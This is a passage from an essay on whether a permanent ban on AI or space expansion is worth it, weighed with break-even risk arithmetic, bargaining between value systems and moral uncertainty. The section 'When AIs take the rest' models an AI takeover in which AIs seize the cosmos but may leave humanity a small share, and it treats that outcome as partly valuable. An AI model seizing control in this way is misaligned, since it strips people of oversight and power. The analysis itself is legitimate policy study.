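A ban might instead begin with tolerable institutions that later fall into the wrong hands. Suppose that a free restrained society would be worth 0.8, but there is a 25% chance that the enforcers become permanent tyrants and reduce its value to 0.1:

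s = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625

With f = 0.9, p* rises from 11% to 31%. If the tyranny had a value of −1, making it as bad as the good society's best feasible rival was good, s would be 0.35 and p* would be 61%. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a society under an immortal dictator could turn out almost anywhere between the best and the worst possible, depending mainly on what the dictator wanted.

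Which technology is banned affects this danger. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, AI enforcers could store copies of themselves in many places and reload the originals to check that their goals had not changed. A world that banned only self-replicating spacecraft could use such enforcers, which would make the ban more durable and any mistake in its design harder to correct. A world that banned advanced AI would have to rely on people, which might make its government less able to last forever but might also make its ban less permanent.

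Going ahead could also produce a dictator, so the risk of tyranny counts against restraint only to the extent that it exceeds the risk from going ahead. Advanced AI might let a small group seize power and keep it, and the galaxies would give that group far more resources to misuse. A defender of an AI ban could argue that it makes permanent tyranny less likely overall. If that is right, f should fall by more than s. The argument is much weaker for a ban on space travel that leaves powerful AI in the hands of a single world government.

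### Goods that a ban might exclude

A free and peaceful society may still lose a great deal if it forbids the best things anyone could create. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a broadly liberal future that bans the most valuable goods because people see them as unnatural or as a threat to order, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Forethought adds that a majority could outlaw something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. A civilization organized around avoiding dangerous technology might be especially prone to such bans. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that too much vigilance about mistakes can make a society meddling, paranoid and closed to improvement.

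On a linear view, such a loss hardly affects the wager. If the forbidden goods would yield a thousand times as much value from the same resources, s for one star falls from 10^−22 to 10^−25. It matters far more on a bounded view that seemed to favour restraint. Suppose a restrained civilization has nine times the resources it needs to get halfway to the ceiling, so that R/(R + k) gives s = 0.9. Without goods that are ten times as efficient, it can achieve only what it could have achieved with a tenth of its resources:

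s = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47

If going ahead would reach the ceiling, the break-even risk rises from 10% to 53%. If the missing goods are a thousand times as efficient, s is below 0.01 and the break-even risk is above 99%.

Nobody knows whether such goods exist. Bertrand Russell wrote of love so ecstatic that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would hesitate to give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years of no net value. That suggests they do not believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known.

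Their judgement may reflect the limits of human minds. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can rarely gain as much that quickly, so selection pressure was stronger for terrible pain than for equally intense joy. Differently designed minds might have joys as extreme as the worst human pain. A ban on digital minds or advanced biotechnology might prevent people from looking for such joys, but a ban on space travel would not.

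### Farmed animals and other minds

A restrained civilization could also continue present cruelties for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If a ban kept the world in that condition, s could be close to zero or negative. A negative s would make the restrained future worse than extinction, so if f was positive, going ahead would be better however high the risk of painless extinction.

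It is also uncertain whether f would be positive. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks whether humanity's continued existence is desirable at all, and raises the concern that, given how we treat animals, we might also mistreat artificial minds that we regard mainly as tools. A ban on digital minds would prevent that abuse because the minds would never exist. But if the ban also blocked the technology that would have made animal farming unnecessary, it would prolong the suffering of farmed animals.

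## What a small share of a settled cosmos is worth

Several writers have said that people could be content with a tiny fraction of the cosmos. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the process for choosing a superintelligent AI's goals need not be perfect, partly because humanity's cosmic endowment is so large that "there is plenty to go around even if our process involves some waste". A commenter on Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expected to satisfy all selfish desires almost immediately, leaving the rest of the cosmos for other minds. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reassured readers who fear that a few rich people will own everything after AI transforms the economy. He wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate,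 so in the worst case they would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

All of these remarks assumed a civilization with extremely advanced technology. None of them defended a permanent ban that keeps humanity at one star, even though humanity might seem to lose very little under such a ban if a moon is enough.

### Two and a half galaxies each

If the 8 billion people alive today equally shared the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, each would get about two and a half galaxies, or 250 billion stars at 100 billion stars per galaxy. Other estimates give smaller shares. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about humanity's place in a world run by AI, uses a figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies, or half a galaxy each. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars between 10^18 and 10^20, or roughly 100 million to 10 billion per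 person. Even the smallest of these shares is far more than anyone needs for a comfortable life.

*If the stars were given out today* describes what people would get if they received stars in proportion to their present wealth. With world wealth at about $400 trillion, each dollar would correspond to about 5 million stars. Someone with $1,000 would get 5 billion stars, while people with no wealth would get none.

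These sums leave out people not yet born. A star like the Sun could easily support ten billion people, but if a civilization used each star to run 10^25 simulated minds, as Bostrom thought possible, each mind would get only about 40 watts. The cosmos has plenty of resources for present people and many descendants, but a total utilitarian could find a use for all of them.

### Little matter or little technology

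A small share might mean owning little matter in a cosmos settled with mature technology, or living in a small world without that technology. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish an "outer realm" of astronomical resources from an "inner realm" of better health, longer lives, greater wellbeing and richer experience. They expect superintelligence to give access to both. The owner of a moon in Amodei's galaxy has very little of the outer realm but could have all of the inner one. A civilization that forbids superintelligence or advanced biotechnology might have little of either.

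Suppose that the matter around one star provides 99% of the benefit that people could ever get from matter, while present technology provides only 20% of the benefit they could get from technology. If the value of their lives is the product of the two, the possibilities are:

| Resources | Mature technology | Present technology |
|---|---|---|
| All reachable stars | 1 | 0.2 |
| One star | 0.99 | 0.198 |

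A ban on interstellar travel alone would have a retained share of 0.99 and a break-even risk of 1%. A ban that also froze technology would have a retained share of about 0.2 and a break-even risk of 80%. The people in this example are almost perfectly content with little matter, but the broader ban would still take away most of what they care about.

The Sun will release about 10^44 joules over its lifetime. If ten billion people could store all of that energy and share it equally, each could use ten times as much power as the average person does today for about 10^22 years. But if a ban prevented them from treating ageing, they would die within about a century and leave nearly all of the energy unused. In Jones's results, lower mortality likewise justified far more risk than extra consumption did.

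Once people no longer died of age or disease, the supply of matter could limit how long they lived. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), a forum post, criticizes a scenario in which people can sell their claims to galaxies and the rich end up with most of them. The post accepts that luxuries have steeply diminishing returns but argues that years of life may not. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long.

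For anyone who values every year equally, a small share would then be a large loss. With the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom took from health economics, a life a thousandth as long would be worth only 0.6% as much. But that curvature describes how people value ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would care about the difference between 10^22 and 10^25 years.

Some kinds of experience may also need a great deal of matter. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people with few resources could never grow into minds as powerful as the largest superintelligences. Many people don't want to become such a mind and would not regard this as a loss, though some might change their view after living for a few thousand years.

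### When AIs take the rest

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity as a whole holds the small share and AIs control everything else, and it presents this as a likely result of the present course of AI development. Superintelligent AIs would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. Even a slight concern for human welfare might lead them to leave people a little matter. Sharing their technology would take almost no additional resources, so people could live as well as that matter allowed.

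This possibility affects the wager, which gives catastrophe a value of 0. If AIs that took over would leave humanity a comfortable sliver, someone who is content with little must give the takeover some higher value c. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p) + pc, and the break-even risk becomes

p* = (1 − s) / (1 − c)

Suppose that s is 0.8, and that after a takeover, AIs would be equally likely to kill everyone or to leave humanity a small share worth almost 1. Then c is about 0.5, and the break-even risk of a takeover rises from 20% to 40%. Contentment with a small share therefore weakens the case for a ban on AI, because it makes a takeover, one of the dangers the ban prevents, less bad. If c were above 0.8, even a certain takeover would not justify the ban.

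Relying on the AIs' generosity would be rash. A commenter on the post repeated an analogy used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For an AI that captured the Sun's output, leaving Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving away a few dollars, but billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. Another commenter replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. A third thought this middle outcome was fragile, because AIs that cared slightly less would let humanity die out and AIs that cared slightly more would share real power.

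On the linear view, a small share of the cosmos has only a small part of the value humanity could have had, but it could still be far better than a ban. If AIs left humanity 0.1% of the affectable universe, people would have about 2 × 10^18 stars, compared with one under a ban. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that different groups might divide resources among themselves, and gives this as a reason to doubt that every future must be either close to the best or close to worthless.

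### What each side can offer

People with satiable values lose little if others take the distant galaxies, while people with linear values lose almost everything under a ban, so the two groups have room to bargain. Forethought imagines a society in which most people hold common-sense views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and let the minority use every other galaxy. The majority would have nearly everything it wanted, and the minority would give up only about one part in 20 billion.

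Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity". It means setting aside a tiny fraction of resources for satiable values that have some support and little opposition. They argue that in a very rich world, getting 0.1% rather than nothing matters enormously, while raising that share to 10% may not matter much. If the 8 billion people alive today shared 0.1% of the affectable universe, each would have about 250 million stars.

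These arrangements divide the benefits of going ahead, but people must also agree to take the risk. Suppose going ahead today carries a 30% risk of extinction. People with satiable values think a restrained future is worth 0.8, so their break-even risk is 20%. Going ahead is worth only 0.7 to them, so they prefer the ban. People with linear values have a break-even risk of nearly 100%, so they prefer to go ahead.

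The linear side cannot win the other side's consent by offering more stars. Even a promise of the best future imaginable would come with only a 70% chance of living to see it, making it worth 0.7 on a scale where that future is worth 1. But the linear side can offer to wait. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable, each year of delay loses about four galaxies out of 20 billion.

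Suppose both sides agree to ban the technology until the risk falls below 20%, and safety research eventually reduces it to 10%. Going ahead is then worth 0.9 to everyone, compared with the 0.8 that people with satiable values would have had under a permanent ban and the 0.7 that people with linear values would have had by going ahead at once.

But the research might fail, so the table assumes a 60% chance that the risk falls to 10% and a 40% chance that it stays at 30%. In the last row, the technology goes ahead at a final deadline even if the research has failed.

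| Policy | Worth to people with satiable values | Worth to people with linear values |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Permanent ban | 0.80 | Almost 0 |
| Ban until the risk falls below 20% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Ban until the risk falls below 20%, with a deadline | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Everyone prefers a temporary ban, with or without a deadline, to a permanent one. However, people with linear values would rather go ahead at once than accept a ban without a deadline, unless the research has at least a 78% chance of success. A ban with a deadline gives both sides more than their original choice would. But people with satiable values would reject the deadline if the research had less than a 50% chance of success.

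Both sides may want to keep waiting after the risk falls below 20%. On the linear view, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about one part in six billion. The most impatient people may be those with modest wants who hope to benefit in their own lifetimes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that whether superintelligence arrives in time to save them matters a lot to people who care strongly about their own survival.

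*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues against this impatience. It suggests that humanity could wait 1,000 years, losing about 4,000 galaxies by doing so, and that people who cannot wait that long could use cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). It also argues that a world able to enforce such a pause could probably prevent other human-made disasters in the meantime. That inference is reasonable for dangers that similar enforcement could control, but a long pause could still fail if enforcement weakened after a few generations.

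### Keeping a temporary ban temporary

People with linear values will accept a temporary ban only if they trust it to end. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless people reauthorize them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and replaced them with definitive ones nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

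A technology ban that expired automatically would reassure people with linear values but worry everyone else, because a deadlocked vote would end the ban even if the risk was still 30%. A ban that continued until people voted to end it would instead worry people with linear values, because a deadlock would keep it in place. MacAskill also warns that groups might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

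The enforcers might never let the ban end. MacAskill describes how a world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the example with a 60% chance of successful research, the ban with a deadline is worth 0.82 on the linear view. If there were a 15% chance that the enforcers would make it permanent, its value would fall to slightly less than the 0.70 from going ahead at once.

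### When trade works and when it fails

Forethought expects the largest gains from trade when groups want different things. Some might want habitable planets or places near Earth, while others don't care where their resources are. Some want benefits soon, and others can wait. Groups can also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

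Two groups with linear values usually have less to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which deity. Each would gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Many linear values may also be selfish or misguided, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival. If altruists with the right values had only a tenth of the resources held by people with linear values, even a successful trade with everyone else might leave them with about a tenth of the cosmos. That would be disappointing, but by their standards still about 2 × 10^20 times as good as a permanent ban.

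The timing of a trade matters because people's priorities change as they become richer. Someone with ordinary needs and a slight wish to own galaxies might happily sell a distant galaxy today for good healthcare and a house. Once that person has every comfort, the wish for galaxies may be the only one left, and they would want a higher price. Giving by today's billionaires suggests that great wealth doesn't make people eager to give up what they don't need. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth could earn, although this may be 20 to 50% of what they actually spend.

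Bargains made before superintelligence are harder to enforce. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts practically unbreakable, but anyone negotiating during a ban on it would have to rely on ordinary treaties. *On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence and let people exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies. If that is right, a promise of the Milky Way is weak compensation for a risk of extinction.

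Early seizure of resources could also leave nothing to negotiate over. A country or company that captured most of the Sun's output could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of that output might be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. If star systems are easy to defend, a "finders keepers" rule would give the first settlers control indefinitely. To prevent this, he suggests new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such laws would temporarily ban expansion without restricting other technologies.

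*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that people who expect present wealth to determine their share of the cosmos will take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their returns. It proposes giving everyone a share that they may not sell. It cites the privatization of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and control passed to a few owners within a decade. But a complete ban on sales would prevent people with modest wants from trading distant galaxies to people who value them more. A better rule might protect enough resources for a very long life and let people trade the rest.

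Threats to create things that others abhor can do more damage than failed trades. Forethought calculates what would happen if people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If the worst things are as bad as the best things are good, the future keeps 98% of its value (0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98). If they are 100 times as bad, its value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and settling more galaxies in the same way would multiply the loss. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their share to people who are willing to make them.

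## Deciding when unsure which view is right

Someone who finds both the linear view and the low-ceiling view plausible still has to decide about a ban. One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. They work out how good each option is on each view, weight the results by their credence in that view (how likely they think it is to be right), and pick the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

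### Averaging three views

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the approach with three utilitarian views. All of them set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

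The unbounded view is linear. Its figure of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia is only illustrative, but replacing it with 10^−22 would hardly change the average. Suppose that a permanent ban guarantees common-sense utopia and that a person has equal credence in the three views. Then

s = (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533

and p* is about 47%. If the person's credence in the linear view is c, and the rest goes to the two bounded views, the break-even risk is

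p* ≈ 1 − 0.8(1 − c)

This gives 20% for c = 0, 47% for c = 1/3 and 92% for c = 0.9. At a 15% risk, going ahead is better even for someone who completely rejects the linear view, because 0.8 is less than the 0.85 required for a ban to be better. At a 30% risk, the ban is better only if c is below 0.125.

### No exchange rate between theories

The calculation assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on every view. The views themselves don't justify this assumption, because each one fixes only the ratios between its own values. Averaging them is therefore like averaging prices in dollars and yen without an exchange rate. Some philosophers deny that there is any correct way to compare values across theories, particularly theories as different as utilitarianism and a morality of absolute prohibitions.

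The rate can determine the decision. Suppose the gap is L times as large on the linear view as on the bounded views. With equal credence in the three views, p* is 24% for L = 0.1, 47% for L = 1, 87% for L = 10 and 99.8% for L = 1,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the scale on which L = 1 because it makes the linear view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If a project at that time would have added one flourishing star system, the share of the best feasible future it achieved would have shrunk by a factor of more than a billion on the linear view, but hardly changed on a view with a low ceiling. The linear view would therefore have lost nearly all its influence over such choices just because the universe turned out to be bigger, which seems absurd.

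The discovery would have left p* for a permanent ban at about 47%, because on the linear view s for one star was already close to zero when only the Milky Way seemed reachable. A total utilitarian could still object that a prize a billion times larger should strengthen the case for pursuing it.

Other scales match the views at different points. With the values in the table and equal credence, they give these results for a ban:

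| Gap that is equally large on every view | s | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best feasible future | 0.53 | 47% |
| Worst to best feasible future | 0.40 | 60% |
| Worst feasible future to extinction | 0.40 | 60% |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

The objection about the size of the universe applies to the first three rows, which all refer to the best or worst feasible future. The last row avoids it by using an outcome of fixed size. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a smaller example, in which the views are scaled so that a stubbed toe counts as the same loss on every view. Matching the views on anything small or familiar greatly favours the linear view, because value on that view keeps growing in proportion to resources long after it has levelled off on a bounded view.

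### Matching the spread of values

Variance normalization rescales the views so that value typically varies by the same amount on each. It starts from a probability distribution over possible futures, calculates the standard deviation of their value on each view, and uses that as the view's unit of value. This is meant to keep the stakes from being generally higher on one view than on another.

To see how this affects a ban, suppose that the only possible futures are extinction (49% likely), common-sense utopia (50%) and the best feasible future (1%). The standard deviation is about 0.1 on the linear view and 0.4 on the bounded views. The gap between extinction and the best feasible future is therefore about 10 standard deviations on the linear view and 2.5 on the bounded views, so the linear view counts four times as much as before.

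| Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 43% |
| 49% | 50% | 1% | 74% |
| 49.99% | 50% | 0.01% | 96% |

The linear view usually gains influence because most futures have a value close to zero on it and only a few are extremely good, so the standard deviation is small compared with the distance to the top. It loses influence slightly in the first row, but only because half of all futures there are the best feasible one, which few people would expect. With this method, p* still ranges from 43% to 96% depending on the distribution of futures, and nobody knows how to choose that distribution.

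### Comparing views in pairs

MacAskill and Moorhouse also try to compare the views directly. The linear view and the view bounded only above both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, and they agree on every choice that involves only bad things, so they plausibly also agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. Good futures can be used to match the view bounded only above with the view bounded on both sides, since any reason for setting the upper bound at a particular level applies equally to both.

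These two steps put all three views on one scale. The worst feasible future is −10,000 on the linear view, so the best is 10,000 and common-sense utopia is 1. On the bounded views, the best feasible future is still 1 and common-sense utopia is 0.8. With equal credence in the three views, s is about 0.0003 and p* is 99.97%.

To show how much the method matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options:

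| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Which option ranks higher depends on how the different views are put on a common scale. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view, the safety-focused option is far better, and the upside-focused option is much worse than extinction. With the values in the paper's table, their average scores are 0.53 and −333. Variance normalization puts the two options close together, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead. Pairwise comparison strongly favours the upside-focused option, which averages 1,667 with the same values, against 167 for the safety-focused option.

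The score of −333 comes almost entirely from the 10% chance of dystopia. If that 10% were extinction instead, the upside-focused option would score 0.7 on every view and beat the safety-focused option even on the extinction-to-best scale. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on which danger it prevents. If going ahead carries no risk of extinction but some risk of the worst feasible future, the ban breaks even when that risk is 0.014% on the extinction-to-best scale and 33% on the pairwise scale.

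For choices between futures that are all at least as good as extinction, MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that the linear view should have more influence than its credence alone would give it. *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar result. It considers five scales and finds none on which the best outcomes would be better if value had a reasonably low ceiling than if value had no ceiling.

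### When the largest stakes dominate

On some of these scales, even a tiny credence in the linear view can determine the answer. Suppose all the views agree on the value of common-sense utopia, and on the linear view the best feasible future is 10^22 times as good as that utopia. Someone who gives the linear view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right would still have a p* of practically 100%. This looks like fanaticism, but driven by an improbable theory rather than an improbable outcome.

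Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar case. Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, more than a billion times the number of humans, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering.

The same reasoning also undermines the dominance of the linear view. If value grew with the square of resources, the best feasible future would be worth 10^44 common-sense utopias, and a credence of one in 10^20 in that view would be enough to outweigh certainty in the linear view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "ultra-fanatical" and very implausible, but a very implausible view can still dominate the decision if the stakes grow faster than credence shrinks.

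*Beyond Existential Risk* makes this point about how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. The best might be ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand times as good. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times more confident in the thousandfold view than in the hundred-thousandfold one. If confidence falls more slowly than the multiple rises, each more extreme view adds more to the probability-weighted average than the one before, and the average has no finite value, as in the St Petersburg game.

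Ignoring stakes altogether would also be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter may still be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because killing would be so seriously wrong if that belief were mistaken. The charge of fanaticism is also much weaker against someone whose credence in the linear view is a third, since that is not a remote possibility. That person has good reason to regard 47% as too low. But the 99.97% figure depends on a way of comparing theories that, applied consistently, would let even stranger theories determine the decision.

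### Saving influence for a larger universe

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another reason to give the linear view less influence. Suppose its supporters and those of the low-ceiling view had to divide influence before learning how big the universe was, with an even chance that they could reach 10^22 stars or 10^30. The larger universe matters a hundred million times as much on the linear view, while the two matter about equally on the low-ceiling view.

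Suppose each side starts with half the influence in both universes. The linear side could trade its half of the influence in the smaller universe for more in the larger one, raising its share there from 50% to 90%. That increase is worth far more to it than what it gave up. The other side would also gain, because it would have all the influence in the smaller universe and 10% in the larger, an average of 55% instead of 50%.

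If we live in the smaller universe, the decision about a ban should then follow the low-ceiling view, and p* goes back to 20%. Learning that the universe is bigger than expected would also increase the linear view's influence, whereas on the extinction-to-best scale it would reduce that influence.

The obvious objection is that nobody made this deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an online essay that restates the argument, accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded to act as if someone had. The result also depends on which facts people imagine not knowing, because they would have no reason to trade if they already knew the size of the affectable universe. We may also be wrong about the limits of our own universe. If future physics could reveal a way to create vastly more value, supporters of the linear view would want to keep their influence over any ban that stopped people from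 finding it.

### A parliament of views

Other approaches avoid a common scale. The simplest is to follow whichever view seems most likely, but the result depends on how we count views. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the linear view and 30% in each of the two bounded views. The linear view is then the most likely, so p* is practically 100%. If we count the bounded views as one, their combined credence is 60%, so p* is 20%.

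Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He was working on the problem with Ord, and called the model a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the analogy into a full approach.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt turn the metaphor into mathematics with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how people reach agreements. For two views, it selects the option, or the lottery between options, with the highest value of

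(A − A₀)^c × (B − B₀)^(1 − c)

Here A and B are an option's values on the linear and low-ceiling views, and c is the credence in the linear view. A₀ and B₀ are the values of the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. Multiplying every value on one view by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and the method needs no exchange rate between the views.

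But an imaginary parliament has no real disagreement point, so someone has to choose one. Suppose that going ahead carries a 30% risk of extinction. It is then worth 0.7 on both views, while a permanent ban is worth almost 0 on the linear view and 0.8 on the low-ceiling view. With c = 1/3, the model gives these results:

| If the delegates fail to agree | Result |
|---|---|
| Each side gets its worse option | A lottery with a one-third chance of going ahead |
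| The ban stays in force | Permanent ban |
| The technology goes ahead | Go ahead |
| A reckless race begins, with a 90% risk of extinction | Go ahead |

In the last row, opponents of the technology have a weak bargaining position because a race would be a disaster for them, while the linear side would rather race than accept a permanent ban. The first row has a different flaw, because the chance of going ahead is one-third whether the risk is 30% or 99%. This happens because the model includes only which of two options each side prefers and cannot compare how much they care.

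Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the model can treat a lottery as a true compromise. Many people torn between two charities would rather split their money than toss a coin and give it all to one. Likewise, a lottery between a permanent ban and an immediate launch is a poor substitute for a cautious plan. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred at least one version of averaging, but they left the question open in the published 2024 version.

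Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a marketplace instead. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and the representatives can trade. This works well for charitable donations and could also work for dividing up galaxies. But an extinction risk can't be divided this way, because one-third of a civilization cannot take the risk without exposing the rest.

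When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two possibilities. One is a lottery with odds that match the credences. One of them finds using lotteries plausible when lives are at stake, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". The other possibility is to choose the option most likely to win that lottery. Under this second rule, p* for a permanent ban would be 20% for anyone whose credence in the linear view is below a half and practically 100% for anyone whose credence is above a half, so a tiny change in credence near a half could reverse the decision.

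### More than two options

Bargaining works better when a good compromise is available. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each of two theories assigns a value of 1 to its own top option and 0 to the other theory's top option, and both assign 0.7 to a third option. In the model, bargaining results in the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

A temporary ban can play this role. In the earlier example of a 30% risk that research might reduce, a ban with a final deadline was worth 0.82 on both views. That is better on both views than a permanent ban or going ahead at once, so all the delegates would reject those two options. They would still disagree about the deadline, because a ban without one was worth 0.86 on the low-ceiling view and 0.54 on the linear view.

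Averaging favours the deadline unless the linear view has less than 12.5% of the total weight. For someone with equal credence in MacAskill and Moorhouse's three views, the linear view has at least 29% of the weight on every scale considered here. The choice of scale can therefore change the verdict on a permanent ban but not on the deadline.

Delegates can also trade across decisions. Suppose a government must decide whether to ban a dangerous weapon that would help space settlement only slightly, and whether to ban self-replicating probes. Supporters of the linear view care mostly about keeping the probes, and supporters of the low-ceiling view care mostly about banning the weapon. These values, which follow the pattern of an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, show how good each combination is on the two views:

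| Policy | Linear view | Low-ceiling view |
|---|---|---|
| Ban neither | 10 | −10 |
| Ban only the weapon | 9 | 9 |
| Ban only the probes | −9 | −9 |
| Ban both | −10 | 10 |

If the delegates have equal numbers and consider both decisions together, they ban the weapon and allow the probes. If they consider the decisions separately, the model's result is a coin toss for each. That gives a one-in-four chance of banning only the probes, a terrible outcome on both views.

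Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a serious problem that the result depends in this way on how we package decisions. The only package that isn't arbitrary would cover every decision a person will ever make, and nobody can plan that far. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a package should contain whatever the person is able to decide now. A government can decide on two bans at once, so under this rule it should decide on them together. But a permanent ban also binds people who will live millions of years later, and no government can now settle everything that their delegates might want in exchange.
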